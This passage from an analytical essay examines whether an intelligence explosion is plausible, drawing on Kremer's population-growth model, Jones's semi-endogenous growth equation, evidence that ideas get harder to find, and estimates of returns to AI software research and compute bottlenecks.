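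In a reply to Garfinkel's essay, Roodman pointed out that growth can be hyperbolic without following Kremer's exact formula. In that formula, the growth rate is proportional to population, which is an exponent of 1. Roodman estimates that the growth rate of output rises with output to the power of about 0.55. Any exponent above 0 makes the model reach infinity in a finite time, so evidence against an exponent of exactly 1 isn't evidence against hyperbolic growth in general.

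Roodman accepted that growth may have accelerated in separate episodes. The economist Robin Hanson described history as three periods of exponential growth, each much faster than the last. Christiano objected that this description needs more adjustable numbers than a smooth curve and still fits the data after 1500 badly. Garfinkel thinks it more likely that early growth was irregular and stayed below some rough upper limit. Even if growth did accelerate in episodes, it could accelerate again. Hanson extrapolated from the earlier periods to a new one in which the economy doubles in days or weeks, but with so few past periods this is little more than a guess.

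Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth* calls the record a "reasonable (though ambiguous) fit" with accelerating growth, which seems fair. Growth today is far faster than it was in ancient times, and the acceleration after 1500 is well documented. Acceleration before then is much less certain. If most of the acceleration happened around the Industrial Revolution, population may have been only one cause among several, and the case for the loop needs evidence other than the growth curve.

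### Five separated regions

Kremer found such evidence in the end of the last ice age. Around 10,000 BC, rising seas largely cut off the Old World, the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and Flinders Island, a small island near Tasmania, from one another. Suppose they all started with similar technology and about the same number of people per square kilometre. The larger regions then had more people and, if the model is right, should have invented more. By 1500, just after Columbus's first voyage, they had reached the following positions:

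| Region | Land (million km²) | Population | People per km² | Technology |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old World | 84 | 407 million | 4.85 | the most advanced |
| Americas | 38 | 14 million | 0.36 | farming, cities, elaborate calendars |
| Australia | 7.7 | 200,000 | 0.026 | hunting and gathering |
| Tasmania | 0.07 | 1,200–5,000 | 0.018–0.074 | hunting and gathering with fewer tools |
| Flinders Island | under 0.01 | 0 | 0 | the inhabitants had died out |

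Tasmanians lacked the boomerang, the spear-thrower and stone tools with handles. They had also lost the ability to make bone tools, which archaeologists have found at older sites on the island. Kremer calculated that if population were unrelated to technology, the chance of the four inhabited regions falling in this order would be 1 in 24. Including Flinders Island, whose people died out some four thousand years after the sea isolated them, lowered the chance to 1 in 120.

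Those odds assume that a landmass's size could matter only through its population, but a larger landmass also has more varied climates and more kinds of plants and animals that people could domesticate. The Old World would have had that advantage even if extra people had contributed no ideas. Also, the extinction on Flinders Island may show only that very small groups are vulnerable.

Kremer's model matches the ranking better than the actual densities. For the model to reach the Old World's density by 1500, the growth rate has to rise by 3.35 percentage points per billion people, more than six times the slope he found in the world series. Even with that slope, the model predicts 0.056 people per square kilometre in the Americas, about a sixth of his estimate. Starting from a larger population in 10,000 BC and treating sub-Saharan Africa as a separate region raises the prediction to about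 0.2. The model does better for Australia and Tasmania, where it correctly predicts almost no increase in density over 11,500 years. The comparison supports a link between population and technology but can't establish how strong it was.

### Do larger groups have more complex cultures?

The anthropologists Michelle Kline and Robert Boyd (2010) examined the link more directly, on a smaller scale, by comparing the tools that ten island societies in Oceania used for fishing and gathering seafood around the time of early contact with Europeans. Islands with larger populations had more kinds of tools and more complicated ones. All the societies had to get food from the sea, so differences in what people needed are less likely to explain the result than in a comparison of continents, although ten societies is a small sample.

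An experiment can hold people's needs and surroundings constant. Maxime Derex and colleagues (2013) had players make virtual arrowheads and fishing nets in a computer game, in groups of two, four, eight or sixteen whose members could learn from each other. Larger groups lost less of what they knew, improved their designs more often, and more often kept both skills. They did better without needing cleverer players. This is probably partly because a larger group is more likely to include someone who has copied a difficult design correctly, and the others can then learn from that person.

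Krist Vaesen and colleagues (2016) argued that the leading mathematical models behind this research link population size to cultural complexity only under implausible conditions, and that the models' predictions conflict with archaeological and anthropological evidence. Their criticism counts against using population to explain particular events in prehistory, such as the Tasmanians' loss of tools. It doesn't overturn the experiment's result, but the experiment was a short game, so it can't show that the same effect drove technology over thousands of years.

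In the experiment, a group of sixteen kept a skill that a group of two lost, but the advantage of size might level off once a group can preserve everything its members know. For growth to keep accelerating, as an intelligence explosion requires, extra people must keep adding new ideas even when the population is already large. Kremer estimated from his long-run data and modern growth rates that doubling the population would multiply research output by about 2.3, perhaps because people in larger populations can specialise and exchange ideas more easily. But he assumed that modern growth had settled into a steady state, and small changes in his assumptions would alter the estimate.

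### Was it intelligence that exploded?

Since 10,000 BC, the number of human brains has increased about two thousandfold and technology has improved enormously, while the brains themselves have changed little. In Ord's terms, this was a labour explosion, or at least the beginning of one. The last twelve thousand years are the relevant period for judging what fixed ability can do, because the oldest part of Kremer's series starts with *Homo erectus*, whose brain was smaller than ours.

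Although people's brains stayed the same as the population grew, their abilities improved. A modern engineer can use algebra, written notes and the results of thousands of earlier engineers to solve problems that no forager could. A defender of the quality requirement could therefore argue that education improved people's minds. But ordinary people produced these improvements by inventing writing and algebra and teaching them to their children. If that counts as better quality, more labour can produce it without a superhuman mind to start with.

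In *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026) go further and argue that every past intelligence explosion was social. On their account, primates became more intelligent as their groups grew, language let knowledge build up over generations, and writing, law and bureaucracy created institutions that could plan further ahead than any of their members. They give the example of a Sumerian scribe who kept grain accounts without understanding what the accounting system did for the economy, and they say the system was in practice more intelligent than he was.

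Evans and his co-authors believe the next intelligence explosion is "already here". In an earlier study, they and their colleagues found that AI models trained to reason through problems act out debates between different points of view. Encouraging these debates made the models more accurate, and rewarding a model only for correct answers made it debate with itself more. AI agents can also copy themselves, divide a task among the copies and combine the results. Evans and his co-authors expect billions of people and eventually trillions of agents to work together in this way, and they think the idea of a single all-powerful mind is almost certainly wrong.

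The history that Evans and his co-authors give is better evidence that groups mattered than that brains didn't. Primate brains grew along with primate groups, and language may also have required changes in the brain. Writing is a clearer example, because people with the same brains lived without it for tens of thousands of years. The debates inside AI models could support either view, since they resemble a group at work but happen within one model that training has made better at reasoning. Evans and his co-authors also don't measure whether any of these changes made the next one come sooner. A new way of thinking together can be hugely important without starting a feedback loop, so new forms of cooperation among AI agents don't show that an explosion has begun.

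The AI researcher François Chollet also thinks that self-improvement happens in civilisation rather than in the individual brain, but he concludes that no explosion will follow. In his 2017 essay *The impossibility of intelligence explosion*, he pointed out that a gifted person born ten thousand years ago would never have learned to read and would have had few intellectual problems to work on. He argued that most of our ability to solve problems lies in books, computers, mathematics and other people, and that civilisation has long used these to make better ones. In his view, smarter AI systems will join this process without changing its pace much, because whenever one part improves, another part holds the process back.

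Yudkowsky answered in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). He argued that human minds depend on their culture but are still far more capable than chimpanzee minds, which depend on their surroundings too. He also thought civilisation was a poor guide to how fast a self-improving system could improve. After three days of playing the board game Go against itself, AlphaGo Zero, a program from the AI company DeepMind, surpassed all the knowledge of the game that players had built up over many generations. This shows that one system can overtake the accumulated work of many people. But Go has fixed rules and a clear winner, so a program can quickly find out whether a move worked, while research into better minds rarely gives such quick answers.

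Yudkowsky's other example was a chess game between Garry Kasparov, then the world's best player, and thousands of people who discussed their moves in an online forum, led by four chess masters. Kasparov won. Yudkowsky concluded that human brains don't combine very efficiently, probably because speech connects them so slowly. This counts against the idea that enough ordinary minds can always match a better one, though a single game is weak evidence, and thousands of people can't easily divide up the choice of one chess move. It also suggests that judging by human history might lead us to underestimate what a large number of AI systems could do, if they can share what they know more easily than people can.

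Chollet claimed that our brains were never a significant bottleneck in designing AI. In reply, Yudkowsky asked what would happen if AI researchers could think a thousand times faster. He guessed that progress might speed up only fiftyfold, because they would still have to wait for their computers to run experiments, but even that would be an enormous change. If he is right, the speed of researchers' brains is one limit on progress, even in a civilisation full of books and computers. His guess supports the idea that extra speed is valuable, but a one-off fiftyfold gain would not be an intelligence explosion.

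Chollet and Yudkowsky also disagreed about how fast civilisation had been improving. Chollet called its progress "measurably linear" and argued that physics had advanced about as much between 1900 and 1950 as between 1950 and 2000. Yudkowsky replied that a glance at world economic output refuted linear progress. They disagreed partly because they used different measures, since output can grow exponentially while major discoveries arrive at a steady rate. Yudkowsky broadly agreed with Chollet about the recent pace of science, which he blamed mostly on bureaucracy. Whatever its cause, a steady pace is a problem for the labour-and-speed view, because the number of scientists rose throughout the twentieth century.

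## Why did ever more researchers not keep growth accelerating?

Income per person in the United States has grown by about 2 per cent a year for 150 years. The number of researchers rose greatly over the same period, and in Kremer's model more people means faster progress, so growth should have kept accelerating. Economists give two main reasons why it didn't. People stopped having more children as they grew richer, and each further percentage gain in technology took more research than the last.

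### Richer people had fewer children

The human feedback loop worked only while extra output led to extra people. Open Philanthropy's report on explosive growth, a separate study from Roodman's, says this link ended in about 1880, when people in the leading economies began to have fewer children as output rose, a change known as the demographic transition. Other countries went through it later, so world population growth kept accelerating until the 1960s.

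The number of researchers kept rising because populations were still growing and a larger share of people went into research. But better technology no longer made the population grow faster. In 1700 a better plough fed more children, some of whom grew up to invent things, whereas in 1990 a better computer made people richer but didn't lead them to have larger families.

The demographic transition can't explain steady growth by itself. If doubling the number of researchers always doubled the growth rate, any increase in their number would have made growth faster, whatever caused the increase.

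### The research equation

The economist Paul Romer published a model in 1990 in which growth does work like that. The growth rate of technology is proportional to the number of researchers, and Romer saw no evidence in recent history that opportunities for research were diminishing. Charles Jones (1995), in *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth*, objected that the record of the industrial countries contradicted this prediction, and he proposed a modified model. Its central equation is:

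**rate of change of A = δ × L<sup>λ</sup> × A<sup>1−β</sup>**

A is the level of technology and L is the number of researchers. The other symbols are constants:

- δ (delta) sets how productive each researcher is to begin with.
- λ (lambda) is how strongly the pace of research responds to more researchers working at once. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers work twice as fast. If λ is ½, they work only 1.4 times as fast, because they duplicate one another's work and have to coordinate. Ord calls this the "stepping-on-toes effect".
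- β (beta) is how quickly ideas get harder to find as technology advances. Ord compares this to fishing out a lake.

In Romer's model, β is 0 and λ is 1, so each researcher adds a fixed percentage to technology. If β is 1, each researcher adds a fixed amount, which is a smaller and smaller percentage as technology grows. If β is above 1, the amount shrinks too.

To find the steady growth rate, divide both sides of the equation by A. The growth rate of technology, g, is then δ × L<sup>λ</sup> / A<sup>β</sup>. More researchers raise it, and more advanced technology lowers it. If the research workforce grows at n per cent a year, the top of the fraction grows at λn per cent. The bottom grows at βg per cent. The growth rate stays constant when the two are equal, so:

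**g = λn / β**

Growth also tends towards this rate from any starting point. If technology grows faster than this, the bottom of the fraction outgrows the top and growth slows down, while the reverse happens if it grows more slowly.

For example, suppose λ is 1, β is 3 and the research workforce grows by 3 per cent a year. Technology then grows by 1 per cent a year. If the workforce suddenly doubles and then keeps growing by 3 per cent a year, technology grows by 2 per cent at first. Half of the extra growth is gone after 14 years, according to a formula in Jones (2022), *The Past and Future of Economic Growth*, and eventually all of it goes, leaving technology 26 per cent more advanced than it would otherwise have been. If, instead of doubling, the workforce stops growing, technology takes 233 years to double and nearly 1,900 more to double again.

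Economists call this theory *semi-endogenous growth*. In the model, growth comes from research, but its long-run rate depends on how fast the research workforce grows, and ultimately on population growth, which is set outside the model. If the human research workforce grows at a constant percentage rate, the result is therefore steady growth rather than an explosion. For growth to keep accelerating indefinitely, the workforce's growth rate would itself have to keep rising.

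### Chips, crops and medicine

In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) tested whether β is above 0 by comparing a technology's growth rate with the number of researchers working on it. To estimate that number, they divided research spending by the wages of skilled workers, so that higher pay didn't count as more research. If β were 0, the growth rate should have risen along with the number of researchers.

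Moore's law is the clearest case. The number of transistors that fit on a computer chip doubled about every two years, or 35 per cent growth a year. Sustaining that rate from the early 1970s to 2014 took the eighteenfold increase in research that Thorstad mentioned, or about 7 per cent growth a year. With λ set to 1, β is the growth rate of research divided by the growth rate of technology, or 7/35, which is 0.2.

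Bloom and colleagues also studied crop yields and medical progress, which they measured by falling death rates from cancer and heart disease. Research productivity fell in these fields too. The estimates of β in the table vary widely. The values in the last column are calculated assuming that λ is 1.

| Technology | β | Researchers needed for the same percentage growth each time technology doubles |
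|---|---|---|
| Computer chips | 0.2 | 1.15 times as many |
| US economy as a whole | about 3 | 8 times as many |
| Corn and soybeans | 6–7 | 64–128 times as many |

The average across all the cases was also about 3. An estimate from one field can't be carried over to another. Suddenly doubling the workforce makes technology 26 per cent more advanced when β is 3, but 32 times as advanced when β is 0.2.

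"Harder" here means that each percentage point of growth takes more research effort. Equitable Growth's *Should-Read*, a short comment on the study, questions that benchmark. Measured by transistors added per researcher, ideas for improving chips became far easier to find. Doubling every two years for forty years makes a chip about a million times denser. There were eighteen times as many researchers by then, so each was adding more than fifty thousand times as many transistors per chip as a researcher in the early 1970s. But an intelligence explosion needs a rising percentage growth rate, so the percentage measure is the right one here.

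### How the United States kept up its pace

If long-run growth depends on population growth, American growth of 2 per cent a year looks too fast. Jones's rough accounts for the period since 1950 divide it as follows:

| Source of growth in income per person | Percentage points a year |
|---|---|
| More people in research, as a share of the population | 0.7 |
| More education | 0.5 |
| Better use of people's talents, as discrimination declined | 0.3 |
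| Population growth | 0.3 |
| More people in paid work | 0.2 |

Jones assumed, rather than measured, that the ratio λ/β is about a third in these accounts, so the figures for research and population are uncertain. But whatever the exact figures, only population growth can continue indefinitely, because people can't spend their whole lives at school and the share of people in research can't exceed 100 per cent. Once the other sources of growth run out, a labour force growing by 1 per cent a year would bring growth of only about a third of a per cent a year at the assumed ratio. That may not happen soon, because many talented people in China and India, and many women everywhere, have never had the chance to become researchers.

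The twentieth century's steady growth was therefore not a settled state. This weakens Kremer's estimate that doubling the population more than doubles research output, because the estimate relies on the assumption that growth had settled.

Jones also asks whether better researchers could replace more researchers. Education makes people more productive. If each year of it adds 5 per cent, twenty years make a researcher about 2.7 times as productive as someone with no schooling. But if the next generation also gets twenty years, it is only as productive as the last, so quality rises once and then stays the same. For quality to grow exponentially, children whose parents had twice as much skill and knowledge would have to learn twice as much in every hour of school, and Jones finds essentially no evidence that they do.

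Historically, the number of researchers grew while their education improved to a limited extent, and the result was steady growth. This history therefore provides little evidence about what happens when minds keep getting better.

### Why does each researcher achieve less?

In the research equation, output per researcher falls because people find the easy ideas first. But economists estimate β by choosing the value that makes the equation fit, so anything else that lowers research productivity over time will also raise their estimate of β.

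Another possible explanation is that researchers are spread over more products. Some economists kept Romer's assumption for each product and argued that the number of products grows in step with the number of researchers, so the number working on each stays the same. Bloom and colleagues studied single technologies such as chips partly to test this idea. If it were right, research productivity in each technology should have held steady, but it didn't. In a later version by the economist Pietro Peretto, new firms dilute the research effort at exactly the rate needed for steady growth. Open Philanthropy's report objects that, in this version, the number of firms would have to grow faster than the population, and a ban on new firms would send output to infinity.

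Researchers may also have to learn more before they can contribute. The economist Benjamin Jones found that as knowledge in a field grows, inventors make their first invention later in life and work in larger teams. This learning burden is different from a shortage of ideas, because a researcher who could absorb a field in a day would avoid most of it.

A third possibility is that the people who enter research later are less suited to it. In a model by Ekerdt and Wu, average research productivity falls only while the share of people choosing research over other work is rising. If this is the main cause, established researchers should be as productive as ever, and the decline should stop when that share stops rising.

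Bad organisation, which Yudkowsky blamed, could have the same effect. Scientists may spend too much time on grant applications, or funders may avoid risky projects. If so, well-run laboratories should do much better than badly run ones on the same problem, and productivity should recover after reforms. The chip industry is hard to explain this way, because its companies competed fiercely and had strong reasons to avoid waste.

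Good ideas may also go unnoticed because nobody can read everything in a crowded field. This depends on how many people are publishing at once, not on how advanced the technology is, so it should lower λ rather than raise β. Steady growth can't separate the two effects because it depends on λ and β only through their ratio. A λ of 1 with a β of 3 gives the same growth rate as a λ of ½ with a β of 1½. A sudden change in the size of a field would be more informative. If half the researchers left, those who remained would each achieve more straight away if crowding had been the problem, but no more than before if the easy ideas had gone.

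*Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas* (Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct challenge to the claim that ideas are getting harder to find. Fort and colleagues point out that Bloom and colleagues measured growth and inferred what had happened to ideas. They instead counted patents, using 1977–2021 records of all US firms with employees, and studied separately how research leads to patents and how patents lead to growth.

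They found that patents per dollar of research spending, after inflation, had risen. The same was true when they counted only breakthrough patents, or gave more weight to patents that other firms cited. Simple patent counts per dollar did fall among publicly listed companies, much as earlier studies had reported. When a firm raised its research spending by 10 per cent, its patents rose by about 2.6 per cent at the start of the period and 4.8 per cent by the end. Firms whose patents grew faster also had faster growth in sales per worker, and this link didn't weaken. The part of growth that a firm's own patents didn't explain did decline, especially after 2002.

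If each patent adds a similar amount to A, these results conflict with the economy-wide β estimate of 3 but not with the estimate of 0.2 for chips. Under that assumption, patents per researcher should rise over time when β is below 1 and fall when it is above 1. Patents are an imperfect measure, because many ideas are never patented and some patents may matter far more than others. Fort and colleagues also acknowledge that their estimates don't prove that the extra spending caused the extra patents.

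If they are right, something other than a shortage of ideas has been holding back growth. They suggest that firms may be benefiting less from other firms' ideas, as one would expect if attention were limited. Regulation or weaker competition could produce similar data. These explanations are less convincing for chip density and crop yields, which are physical measures of the technology itself. The evidence that improvements get harder is therefore fairly strong for particular technologies. But the figure of 3 for the whole economy may be due in large part to factors unrelated to ideas.

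The cause also affects how far the human record applies to AI. A shortage of easy ideas would affect any researcher, human or AI. But long training and a limited supply of talented people matter much less if a laboratory can copy a trained system. AI researchers might then face a lower β than human researchers do, though nobody has measured how much of the human β comes from human limitations.

### Did headcount fail?

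Sceptics of the labour-and-speed view can point to the last century as a test of it. The number of researchers rose many times over, and they had better education and tools, but growth didn't accelerate. This is strong evidence against Romer's prediction, and against the idea that ten times as many researchers would permanently make technology grow ten times as fast.

It is much weaker evidence against a feedback loop. With any β above 0, a research workforce growing at a constant percentage rate leads to steady growth, whether or not an explosion would follow if technology increased the number of researchers. The twentieth century didn't test whether one would, because the demographic transition had already broken the link between technology and the number of researchers. Defenders of the labour-and-speed view say that only this link was missing. According to Open Philanthropy's report,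 AI could restore it if AI systems can replace people in research and production, since more ideas would lead to more output, more output to more AI systems, and more AI systems to more ideas.

The report concludes that growth of over 30 per cent a year by 2100 is plausible but far from certain. It also considers stagnation plausible, because slower population growth would mean slower growth in the number of researchers. It cites a survey in which economists expected income per person to grow by about 2.1 per cent a year until 2100, and all of them gave a 90 per cent chance that growth would be below 5 per cent. But the survey showed them only twentieth-century growth figures and didn't mention AI.

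Machines could restore the link in production as well as in research. Jones notes that population grows exponentially because living things reproduce in proportion to their numbers. Machines that build machines would also multiply in this way. *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023) shows that growth would speed up dramatically if machines could replace workers throughout production. If each machine could also build more machines per year as technology improved, growth would become superexponential. Scarce land would limit this, but even if landowners received 5 per cent of income, steady growth could be more than ten times as fast as before. Trammell and Korinek are less sure about automating research alone, which might accelerate growth a great deal or leave it bounded, depending partly on how well research can proceed in parallel.

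The link also has to be strong enough to overcome β. In Kremer's model with a landowners' share of a third, population rises with the cube of technology. Substituting this into the research equation gives an exponent p of 1 + 3λ − β for growth in A. If λ is 1 and β is 3, p is 1, so even the old link between technology and population would have produced only exponential growth. Explosive growth would have needed a lower β. If an AI workforce grows only in proportion to its own efficiency, the link is weaker, and with the same λ explosive growth would need a β below 1.

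## Could many AI researchers of fixed ability start an explosion?

More efficient software lets the same computer chips run more AI researchers, even if none of them is any cleverer. This restores the link between technology and the number of researchers that the demographic transition broke. In symbols:

**L = C × A**

L is the number of AI researchers, C is the computing power they run on, and A is the efficiency of the software, meaning how many researchers one unit of computing power can run. Putting C × A in place of L in Jones's research equation gives:

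**rate of change of A = δ × C<sup>λ</sup> × A<sup>1+λ−β</sup>**

If computing power stays fixed, this is the growth equation with p = 1 + λ − β. Growth is explosive when p is above 1, which means that λ is greater than β or, equivalently, that the returns to research, r = λ/β, are above 1.

The condition compares two effects of doubling A. The workforce doubles, so it does 2<sup>λ</sup> times as much research each month. But ideas become harder to find, so the next doubling takes 2<sup>β</sup> times as much research. Progress speeds up if the research done each month grows by more than the research needed for the next doubling.

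Suppose λ is 0.8 and β is 0.6. After each doubling of efficiency, the workforce does research 1.74 times as fast, but the next doubling needs 1.52 times as much research, so it takes about 0.87 times as long. If β is instead 1.0, the next doubling needs twice as much research and takes about 1.15 times as long. The table assumes that the first doubling takes six months.

| | β = 0.6 | β = 0.8 | β = 1.0 |
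|---|---|---|---|
| First doubling | 6 months | 6 months | 6 months |
| Fifth doubling | 3.4 months | 6 months | 10.4 months |
| Tenth doubling | 1.7 months | 6 months | 20.9 months |
| All ten together | 2.9 years | 5 years | 10.1 years |

When β is 0.6, all the doublings after the tenth would fit into the following year, so efficiency in the model becomes infinite after about 3.9 years. When β is 1.0, efficiency still rises a thousandfold in ten years, but progress keeps slowing.

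Continued growth in computing power matters more than a one-off increase in chips. With λ at 0.8 and β at 1.0, the feedback is too weak to cause an explosion, but software efficiency still ends up growing four times as fast as computing power, because extra AI researchers improve the software and better software allows more of them to run.

### Estimating the returns to software research

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson estimated r for AI software in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), published by the research organisation Forethought. They define r as the number of times software doubles when the total research ever done on it doubles. If research grows at a steady percentage rate, r equals λ/β.

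In one toy model, every AI researcher writes one paper a month and never gets better at it. The papers only reduce the computing power each researcher needs. One researcher writes the two papers needed for the first doubling of efficiency in two months, after which the same chips can run two researchers. If each doubling takes three times as many papers as the last, the next two doublings take 3 months and 4.5 months. If each takes only one and a half times as many, they take 1.5 months and about 1.1 months, and infinitely many doublings would take eight months in total. The dividing line between slowing down and speeding up is where each doubling takes twice as many papers as the last, which corresponds to r = 1.

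Progress can be fast even while it is slowing. If the first doubling takes a month and r is 0.7, the next four take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, so software improves about thirtyfold in under a year. If r is 3, those four doublings take 19, 12, 8 and 5 days. These figures assume that λ is 1, which ignores duplicated work. A lower λ would make the doubling times change more gradually but wouldn't change the value of r that separates accelerating from slowing progress.

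The workforce could be large from the start. Training a leading model takes far more computing power than running one copy, and Eth and Davidson estimated that the chips used for training could afterwards run hundreds of thousands of copies. They expected the number to reach many millions within a few years. But the first systems to match human experts might need thousands of seconds to do what an expert does in one. Ten million copies would then do the work of only a few thousand people until efficiency improved.

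Nobody can yet observe AI researchers doing all the work, so estimates of r come from human research. For example, if software efficiency grew by 40 per cent while cumulative research effort grew by 30 per cent, r would be a little above 1. The research group Epoch AI made several estimates by counting researchers in each field. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) collects later ones. The table combines these estimates with the figures that Eth and Davidson used.

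| Kind of software | Central estimate of r | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Image recognition (three estimates) | 1.2, 1.3 and 1.4 | 0.4–3.6 at the widest |
| Language models | 1.9 | 1.1–3.2 |
| Chess programs | 0.8 | 0.5–1.1 |
| Learning by trial and error | 1.6 | not given |
| Linear programming | 1.1 | not given |
| Solvers for logic problems | 3.5 | not given |
| Algorithms of all kinds | about 4 | very rough |

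Some of the evidence is crude. The last figure, 4, comes from dividing the typical algorithm's improvement on large problems, 28 per cent a year, by the growth in the number of American programmers and computer science graduates, about 7 per cent a year. This is a crude comparison because most programmers weren't trying to improve those algorithms.

Eth and Davidson's overall guess was that r is between 1 and 4. To reach this range, they raised the estimates for efficiency, perhaps by up to a factor of two for improvements made after the main training run, such as better prompting, and plausibly by another factor of two for new abilities. Without these adjustments, which are judgements, several of the central estimates are close enough to 1 that a modest error would change the prediction from an explosion to a slowdown.

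Most of these figures also describe the computation needed to *train* a model, whereas the size of the workforce depends on the computation needed to *run* one. Tadepalli therefore starts from the computation needed to run a model that reaches a fixed score on a set of graduate-level science questions. This amount fell 3.2-fold a year, with a range of 1.5 to 6.8. After averaging this with three other measures, Tadepalli estimates that efficiency improved about 2.5-fold a year. Staff numbers at the leading laboratories grew about 2.4-fold a year, which gives an r of 1.07, with a range of 0.45 to 2.52. The periods don't match, since the staff figures begin in late 2022 and the figures for running a model begin in April 2024.

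Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, assume that efficiency and research effort each triple every year, which makes r exactly 1. They chose the figure for research effort partly because the laboratories don't publish how they divide their spending between staff, experiments and AI labour, so the agreement with Tadepalli's estimate is weaker support than it looks. Even a precise measurement of r would apply only to the range of technology it came from. Ord points out that later gains can be larger or smaller, so returns above 1 today are evidence for an explosion but can't confirm one.

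### When other fields join in

AI researchers could improve chips as well as software. Suppose r is 0.6 in each field, which is too low for progress in either one alone to cause an explosion. A 10 per cent larger workforce eventually makes software and chips each about 6 per cent better, and together these improvements make the workforce about 12 per cent larger. This is more than the original 10 per cent, so growth accelerates. In this simple case, growth accelerates if the two values of r add up to more than 1.

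Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, modelled an economy with any number of research sectors whose discoveries help one another. They also included an economic loop, in which higher output pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive if the two kinds of loop together are strong enough to overcome diminishing returns. In a simulation based on trends in AI progress, automating all software research but only 5 per cent of research elsewhere led to a singularity within six years.

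A small share of other research can matter if the field is improving fast, even when people still do most of the work in it. Eth and Davidson put r for AI chips at about 5, which matches the β of 0.2 that Bloom and colleagues found for chip density. If AI labour did 5 per cent of chip research and counted in proportion, chips would contribute 0.05 × 5, or 0.25, to the sum. Software would then need an r of only 0.75. This illustration is much simpler than the calculation that Davidson and his co-authors made.

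The equations, though, treat building new chips as a smooth process. Ord suggests that the loop takes decades when it runs through a successor to today's most advanced chip-printing technology, compared with months when it runs through a better training method. The six-year result also assumes that software research is fully automated from the start, so it describes what might follow automation and can't be used to date an explosion.

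AI labour can grow quickly even without such a loop. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) argue that it is growing far faster than human labour and could produce a century of technological progress in a decade. Cunningham and colleagues cite growth of about 3.3-fold a year in the world's stock of AI chips and about threefold a year in training efficiency. If running costs fall as fast as training costs, the number of AI researchers that the chips could support rises about tenfold a year, faster than any human workforce can keep growing.

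MacAskill and Moorhouse assume that research effort grows with cognitive labour to the power of 0.7, because wages make up about 70 per cent of American spending on research and development. Ten times as much labour then produces five times as much research effort, if everything else stays the same. Suppose technology normally improves by 1 per cent a year, β is 3 and λ is 1. To get a century of progress in a decade, cognitive labour would have to grow about 2,000-fold over the decade, both to make progress ten times as fast and to make up for ideas getting harder to find. If cognitive labour grew tenfold each year, it could rise that much in three and a half years.

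Such a decade would transform the world, but it wouldn't by itself be an intelligence explosion. Much of the growth in AI labour comes from companies spending more on chips, and that growth would slow when they ran out of money, electricity or factories, unless the economic loop supplied more. MacAskill and Moorhouse also allow that extra research might take a fixed few years to produce new technology.

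### Can researchers do without more experiments?

In the equation for A, researchers are the only input to research. But someone who thinks of a better way to train AI systems usually has to test it, which takes computing power. According to an estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite, 90 per cent of the computing power that OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went into experimental training, and only 10 per cent went into the final training of its products. A million extra AI researchers might spend most of their time waiting for chips to run their experiments, and running the researchers themselves would also take up chips. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power devoted to running AI coders had grown a hundredfold in six months.

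How much this matters depends on how well extra labour can replace extra experiments. Economists measure this with the *elasticity of substitution*, σ (sigma). If σ is 0, research needs labour and experiments in fixed proportions. If σ is above 1, enough labour can make up for any shortage of experiments. The table shows how research output changes as labour grows while the computing power for experiments stays fixed, assuming the two start out equally important.

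| σ | Output with 100 times the labour | Output with a million times the labour |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| ½ | 2 | 2 |
| 1 | 10 | 1,000 |
| 2 | 30 | 250,000 |

Even the middle case, where σ is 1, makes an explosion harder. If research effort grows in proportion to labour to the power of 0.7, as MacAskill and Moorhouse assume, and the other inputs stay fixed, the condition for an explosion changes from λ > β to 0.7 × λ > β. In the example with λ at 0.8 and β at 0.6, the left side falls to 0.56, which is below β, so progress slows down.

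Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, made the first estimate of σ for leading AI laboratories, using changes in the relative prices of researchers and computing power. In their baseline model, the two appeared to be strong substitutes, in which case an explosion could happen on a fixed stock of chips. When they allowed for the growing size of the experiments needed at the frontier, the estimate fell to about 0, in which case extra labour might achieve very little. The data on spending and wages were limited, and Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive.

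These two results differ so much because better software can reduce the computing power needed for experiments as well as for AI researchers. Suppose each experiment trains a model of a given ability. When training becomes twice as efficient, a laboratory can run twice as many experiments on the same chips, and the supply of experiments keeps up with the supply of researchers. The condition is then λ > β again, even if σ is 0. But if experiments are informative only when they use as much computing power as the largest current models, better software gives researchers a better model from each experiment but no additional experiments. Which result applies depends mainly on how much researchers can learn about large systems from small experiments.

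Eth and Davidson think AI researchers can learn a great deal from small experiments. OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the computing power. AI researchers might also find errors before an experiment begins, stop it as soon as the answer is clear, and concentrate on improvements that need little computation, such as better prompts or tools for existing models. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) lists similar methods. All of these would help, but most would raise the value of each experiment only once. To sustain an explosion, that value would have to keep rising as the workforce grew.

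The historical estimates of r cover a period when computing power grew rapidly, so some of the progress attributed to researchers may have come from larger experiments. Researchers may also have found easy ideas at each new scale, and a laboratory with a fixed stock of chips could not reach new scales. For these reasons, Eth and Davidson lowered their guess for r from between 1 and 4 to between 0.5 and 2, which puts 1 in the middle of the range on a ratio scale.

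Hans Gundlach and colleagues tried to separate the two sources of progress by retraining older kinds of model with and without particular innovations. Tadepalli reports that they accounted for a 6,930-fold gain in training efficiency between 2012 and 2023. Innovations whose benefit depends on scale multiplied efficiency 2,700 times, and the rest multiplied it only 2.6 times, or by about 9 per cent a year. Given Tadepalli's figure for growth in research staff, that rate implies an r of only about 0.1. This is probably too pessimistic for the future, because a laboratory that already has a huge stock of chips would benefit at once from any new idea that works well at large scale. But it suggests that no number of researchers could have made most of the past gains on the chips of 2012.

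Laboratories could measure σ much more directly by giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and computing power. Cunningham and colleagues suggest using AI labour to make such experiments cheaper, or asking managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both.

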